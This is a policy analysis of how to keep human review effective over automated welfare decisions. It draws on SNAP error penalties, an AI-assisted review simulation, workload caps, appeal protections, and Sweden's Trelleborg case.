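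*States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced roughly 100 bills in 35 states in response to the 2025 law's SNAP changes, and that many of these bills would make it harder for eligible families to get help. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, surveyed 39 states and found them investing heavily in training and quality control. Charging states for payment errors seems to lead them to fund payment checks, but it gives them no similar reason to check refusals.

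The samples are also too small to place a state reliably in the bands set by law. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a state's true rate typically lies within about 2.2 points of the published figure, while the 5% and 10% bands are only two points wide. With Kentucky's 2023 rate of 7.27%, they estimate a 69% chance that a fresh sample would put the state in the same band, a 22% chance that it would owe twice as much and a 9% chance that it would owe nothing. A state could therefore improve its checks and still see its published rate rise by chance. An older penalty, still in force, applies only if even the low end of the margin of error is too high two years running.

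In early December 2026, Congress was considering a farm bill that would give states two more years before they have to pay, according to Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026).

### A simulation of cheaper review

If states have to pay, they will want the cheapest way to get their payment error rates below 6%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses public SNAP audit records from 2024 to simulate review by experienced staff before payments go out.

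In one approach, a learned model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers start at the top and check set parts of each file, such as earnings, without knowing whether or where there is an error. In another, a large language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage figure that doesn't match the payslip. In a combined approach, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

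The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%. Combined review got 26 below 6%, risk ranking alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where both combined review and risk ranking alone could do this, risk ranking alone cost a median of about seven times as much as combined review. Review generally cost far less than the lowest penalty a state would face.

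The main assumptions were these:

| | Ordinary check of one part of a file | Check of one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that AI flags an error visible in the file | – | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | – | 80% |

Much of the advantage follows from these numbers. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct about 7.7 errors. In the same hour, the reviewer could make six ordinary checks and would correct three errors even if every check landed on one. Chohlas-Wood created the flags from errors that auditors had recorded, leaving some out and adding false ones, and no language model read real case files.

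Combined review still cost less than risk ranking alone when the assumptions changed, but the size of the advantage varied. Risk ranking alone cost 2.5 times as much if ordinary checks succeeded 90% of the time, 4.2 times as much if each flag took ten minutes, and 14 times as much if each ordinary check took 20 minutes.

The costs don't include building the AI system or correcting the errors reviewers find. The public records also exclude households that didn't qualify, which makes the starting error rates lower than the official ones and the 6% target easier to reach. The simulated AI can't flag a job an applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would show it.

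The simulation counts only payment errors, so it can't show whether the reviews would help people a state wrongly refuses. Chohlas-Wood warns that wrong flags could delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for more documents, and recommends that pilots measure both.

The catch rates of 80% for flagged errors and 50% for ordinary checks are both guesses, and the 80% may be too high if reviewers dismiss flags in a hurry. A state could measure both rates by planting known errors in a few hundred files before it pays for the AI.

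## Funding, staffing and authority rules that protect review

Even if a test shows that Jonas and his colleagues catch only a tenth of the software's errors, the agency can still decide that better review costs too much. Lawmakers could limit that choice with rules on funding, workload and authority. They have written few such rules for automated decisions, so some of the best evidence on them comes from welfare hearings and medical laboratories.

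### Capping adverse decisions

A capacity cap lets an agency issue only as many adverse decisions as its reviewers have time to check. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers, each with six hours a day for casework, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Each reviewer can check 24 cases a day, so the agency can check 480. If the software proposes 600 adverse decisions that day, 120 have to wait.

| Reviewers at work | Minutes per case | Adverse decisions a day |
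|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 480 |
| 16 | 15 | 384 |
| 20 | 5 | 1,440 |

Tying the cap on adverse decisions to the number of reviewers protects review when posts stay empty. If four reviewers leave, the agency has to issue fewer adverse decisions instead of sending them out unread. The cap works only if the checking time per decision is fixed, because a manager who cuts the check from fifteen minutes to five can triple the limit without hiring anyone.

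The cap also changes what understaffing costs the agency. Suppose each of the 600 decisions would stop a payment of $50 per working day, and nine in ten are right. After 20 working days, 2,400 cases are waiting, and the agency is still paying $120,000 a day on them. Five more reviewers would have prevented this backlog for $2,700 a day, at the staff cost used earlier. Without a cap, the agency saves money by not hiring them.

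In this example, $108,000 of the daily $120,000 goes to people who no longer qualify. A minister who sees that figure may abolish the cap instead of hiring. An agency could also avoid the cap by relabelling adverse decisions, as Indiana did when it closed applications for "failure to cooperate". To prevent this, the law would have to count toward the cap any action that stops or refuses money.

A cap does much less for new applicants. Marta gets nothing while her refusal waits in the queue, and she can't appeal until she receives it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff numbers to rise with caseloads, and suggest that agencies consider presuming a positive decision when late oversight delays a case. Businesses in the EU already have a similar protection under the 2006 Services Directive, which generally treats a licence as granted if the authority misses its own deadline. A benefits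 agency may never recover money it pays this way, so a provisional payment for a few weeks seems easier to defend than an automatic award.

No benefits agency seems to have adopted such a cap, so the case for it rests on arithmetic.

### A minimum time per case

Some medical reviewers have legal limits on their workload. In American laboratories, cytotechnologists check slides of cervical cells, most of them normal, for signs of cancer. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked screeners were missing cancers, Congress tightened the law. Federal rules now limit each screener to 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes a slide, and specify that this is a maximum, not a target. Each laboratory must set lower limits for individuals based on their performance and recheck at least a tenth of the slides its screeners call normal.

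Under the same limit, a slide counts as half if software picks out the parts most likely to matter and the screener looks only at those. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such software average no more than 70 slides per screener a day, so the legal maximum may be too high. Still, the rules show that a government can limit the workload of people who look for rare errors and inspect for compliance.

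A fixed minimum review time for every case would waste effort on easy ones. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

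A daily maximum of 24 cases per reviewer would let Jonas spend five minutes on a simple refusal and 40 on Marta's. Inspectors could also check it easily, because the agency records how many decisions each person signs. A record of minutes spent on each case would be easier to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

### Protecting the budget and publishing cuts

A protected review budget is money that the agency may spend only on reviewers. If the finance ministry can't cut it, nobody can count the reviewers' wages as a future saving before there is evidence that the software needs less checking.

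A budget that protects review has to rise with the number of decisions. In the earlier example, $1.5m paid for ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions. If automation doubles the number of decisions, the same $1.5m pays for only five minutes each, and the agency can truthfully say that it has not cut the budget. Managers can also spend protected money on related services. England gives councils a public health grant that they may spend only on public health, and some councils have used it for services that their general budgets used to cover.

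Central governments can pay part of the cost instead. The US federal government has long paid half of what states spend on running food assistance, but a 2025 law cuts its share to a quarter from October 2026. Each caseworker will then cost a state 50% more, while the same law also makes states pay for payment errors that caseworkers might catch.

A duty to publish cuts to review would cost almost nothing. The budget would show savings on reviewers separately from savings from making payments to fewer people. The duty would miss posts left vacant without a decision to cut them, so the agency should also publish how many reviewers it has and how many cases each one handles. Publication alone wouldn't restore the money, and an agency may willingly advertise a cut as efficiency.

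Swedish law requires employers to negotiate with unions before making important changes to how people work. Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents many social workers, argues in its guidance that this requirement covers algorithms that take over central tasks. The union can bring up the number of reviewers while the agency can still change the contract, though the agency doesn't have to agree.

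### Charging the agency for errors found on appeal

If an agency had to pay a charge for every decision it lost on appeal, wrongful refusals would appear in its accounts. The United States has a limited version of this rule. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a federal agency that loses in court must generally pay the winner's legal fees from its own funds, unless its position was "substantially justified". People who sue over Social Security disability benefits often recover fees this way, but they must go through the agency's own hearings before they can sue.

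If one in ten of the extra people refused appealed and won, Marta's agency would still gain from its two-minute reviews unless the charge for each loss exceeded $21,000 on top of the benefit. A charge that large would also give the agency a strong reason to make appeals difficult, or to avoid formal losses by settling just before each hearing, which would at least get people their money.

Basing the charge on a random sample of decisions would avoid most of this, because the agency couldn't lower its bill by discouraging complaints. The American food assistance program uses this method for payment errors but not for wrongful refusals.

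### Authority to override, and safety in using it

In Australian aged care, a department used a user guide to withdraw staff's power to override automated results. Writing that power into statute would prevent this. The Australian Senate's bill would do so, but it would only allow overrides that increase support, as New Zealand's law already does. A power limited to increases can't make a claimant worse off, although staff can still use it to favour people they like.

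Software can stop officials from using authority the law gives them. Officials at Sweden's Public Employment Service can't write out their full reasons for removing a jobseeker from its register. They must pick one of eight preset reasons and perhaps add a note. Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen called this unacceptable in *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings in the design*. A later decision, *Arbetsförmedlingen får allvarligt kritik*, seriously criticised the agency because its software still made it hard to give reasons. The agency had to put the full explanation for one man's removal from a job programme in a separate document.

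Those cases concern the reasons given for decisions, not the outcomes, but an official who can't record why a case is unusual will have trouble treating it as unusual. In *Algorithmic Rule*, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) write that employees often find it difficult and sometimes impossible to reject a decision that software proposes. They give no figures, and Vinge is chief economist of the union Akademikerförbundet SSR, but the Swedish decisions show how this can happen. An inspector could test for it by asking an official to override the software's proposed decision in a dummy case.

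Staff also need protection when they use their power to override. A law could forbid managers to punish overrides made in good faith or to set targets for keeping the number of overrides low. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, recommend making people responsible for oversight only if they also get the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Their fieldwork took place in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), so it supports a rule for benefits offices only by analogy. A law protecting overrides would also be easy to evade, because a manager who dislikes them can let a reviewer's temporary contract run out without mentioning them.

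More overrides wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions, and Green concludes that a system needing many of them should be fixed or scrapped. The experiments he cites are a good reason to measure how often reviewers catch errors, but a weaker reason to remove their power to override, since Marta's rent is due this month and an agency may take years to fix its software.

### Paying until a person has decided

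The best-established protection is to continue a person's benefits until they have had a hearing. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York couldn't stop people's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing, because an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting. Under federal rules, Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and food assistance still continue during an appeal if the person asks for a hearing in time.

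An agency that must keep paying people until their review is finished gains nothing from slow review. Suppose it wants to stop 1,000 payments of $250 a week, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. If each review takes two weeks, the agency pays out $500,000 in the meantime, $450,000 of it to people who don't qualify. If it hires enough reviewers to finish in two working days, it pays out only $100,000.

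In a Swedish case, the authorities collected a debt before deciding that it had to be repaid. A parent told the Social Insurance Agency that their son had given up his studies, which affected the family's maintenance support. Fully automated software checked for four listed circumstances that could be reasons not to send the debt for collection, and found none. After hearing about the change, the agency took eight and a half months to decide that the parent had to repay the money, and by then the enforcement authority had already collected it. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen criticised the delay.

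To keep their payments during an appeal, American claimants usually have to ask for a hearing within days of the notice, and they may have to repay the money if they lose. Both conditions will put off some people who would have won, and the protection doesn't help anyone who never opened the notice. A stronger rule would continue every payment until an official had looked at the case, whether or not the person objected.

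Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in Goldberg, predicted that governments would respond by investigating people much longer before paying them anything. If he was right, protecting those already on the rolls makes people like Marta wait longer. In 1976, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the court refused to extend the same right to disability benefits. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how far a hearing would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. An agency that has measured its error and catch rates could use them to make the same comparison.

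### A body that can stop the system

Someone outside the agency could order it to stop. Data protection authorities in the EU can already ban an organisation from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, including with fixed-rule software. Most ombudsmen can only criticise and recommend. Sweden's ombudsman had to criticise the same agency's software more than once, and the Australian department merely "noted" its Ombudsman's recommendation on aged care.

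An outside body also has to know that a system exists and how it performs. In February 2024, Computer Weekly reports, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found that a machine-learning model used to pick benefit payments for fraud checks treated groups differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this through a freedom of information request. AUTO-WELF proposes a national Algorithm Ombudsman in each EU country and a public register that would include simple rule-based systems, which the AI Act mostly leaves out.

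Courts can fill some of the gap. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (2025), Fraser and Stardust interviewed Australian litigators, activists and scholars. They argue that accountability will depend partly on enforcing existing laws, because new rules on automation face political resistance. But lawsuits are slow. Robodebt's settlement came years after the scheme issued its first debts.

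Stopping a whole system can hurt the people it serves. New Zealand's heating payment reaches more people than the ministry's staff could easily pay by hand. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to be able to switch quickly to a process run by people. An agency that has let its caseworkers go can't do that, so a regulator may hesitate to stop its system. An order that suspends only refusals, cuts and debts would let payments continue.

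### Making the agency prove its plan first

Green would move the main check to before an agency starts using a system. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, begins with a written report on whether the software belongs in the decision at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

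| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people | People only |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly people |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have people and software share the work must show by experiment that people can oversee the system and that using it improves decisions. Green suggests testing the system first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use it. The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. He borrows this last step from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval since 2018 before using surveillance technology.

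At Marta's agency, deciding whether three months of overdue wages count as regular pay takes discretion, but comparing income with a limit does not. The report would probably recommend leaving the comparison to software and sending conflicts between income records to officials.

Requiring agencies to test human review before a system is approved would make it harder to buy one on the promise of untested review. The evidence for Green's diagnosis is good, but the process is only a proposal, and he found no policy that required such experiments. It would delay useful systems along with bad ones. A manager could also evade it by testing ten-minute reviews, winning approval, and cutting them to two minutes the next year. To prevent that, approval would have to lapse whenever reviewers' time, staffing or authority fell below what the agency had tested.

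### Automating only the good news, and Trelleborg

Requiring a person to check every decision also delays payments that the software would have made correctly at once. An agency can avoid this by letting software approve claims alone and sending every proposed refusal to an official. If a fifth of the 100,000 decisions at Marta's agency are refusals, checking each refusal for 15 minutes costs $450,000 a year, compared with $1.5m for checking every decision for ten minutes. Officials would still read every case that the software wrongly proposed to refuse.

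Automating approvals and leaving refusals to staff has been tried more than the other alternatives, and New Zealand already pays its heating supplement this way. An agency that did this would need random audits to find wrong approvals, and fraudsters would look for answers that the software accepts. Officials would also know that any file they received had failed the automatic check, which may incline them to refuse. Nobody seems to have measured how automating approvals affects the accuracy of staff refusals.

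Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality of about 46,000 people, started close to this design and then went further. It was the first in Sweden to automate decisions on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people with no other income. *Robot takeover* (Ranerup and Henriksen, 2019), an early conference paper, describes the process. A new applicant applies online and meets a caseworker, usually the next day, to agree on a plan for finding work. The software, which follows fixed rules, copies the person's details into the case system, checks a national database for other benefits, calculates the payment and refuses the application if it finds no active plan.

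The municipality automated approvals in 2017 because they were easier to program. By August of that year the software made about 41% of decisions on its own. In July 2018 staff added templates for refusals so the software could issue some of them. Caseworkers kept the more complicated refusals and all appeals. Help-desk staff explain a refusal to anyone who wants to appeal, but won't write the appeal for them.

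In Trelleborg, the wait for a decision had fallen from about eight days to one by December 2014, before the municipality introduced digital applications or the software. Although Trelleborg is often cited as proof that automation speeds up decisions, a reorganisation that put the work under the labour market agency probably contributed more. The number of officials handling applications fell from eleven to three. One caseworker told the researchers that they now had more time for appeals and expert opinions. The researchers interviewed politicians, managers and staff but no claimants, and they give no figures on how many automated refusals were wrong.

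Appeals also depend on knowing why the software refused. Simon Vinge's union waited almost a year for a clear account of how Trelleborg's system made decisions, and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen. A journalist had to go to court to get the source code, which judges ruled a public record in 2020. The copy other reporters then received also contained residents' personal data.

Evidence from other Swedish municipalities is mixed. Score (2021), a research centre in Stockholm, reports that 17 had automated the handling of social assistance by the end of 2019 and more than 100 planned to. A few years later, only around a tenth of Sweden's 290 municipalities used such software. Svensson (2023), in *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers in five of them and doubted that they had become more efficient, because the technology took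 up so many resources. According to AlgorithmWatch, caseworkers in Kungsbacka feared that a model built around getting people into work would miss other concerns, such as a child's welfare.

Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, compared 800 cases from four municipalities, half from before the automation software was introduced and half from after. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, especially on requests for costs outside the standard national allowance. The researchers found no significant link between the software and the outcomes, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as local policy. They also concluded that individual assessments still need people.

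So the Trelleborg case supports automating approvals and keeping an early meeting with a caseworker, but it doesn't yet support automating refusals, even with human appeals. A rule that looks simple isn't necessarily safe to automate either. Gothenburg used software to assign school places, and FEPS (2025), a European think tank, describes extensive harm to thousands of children from a seemingly straightforward system. The software measured distances in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the middle of the city. Parents could appeal against their own child's place, but an appeal didn't correct the distances for other children.
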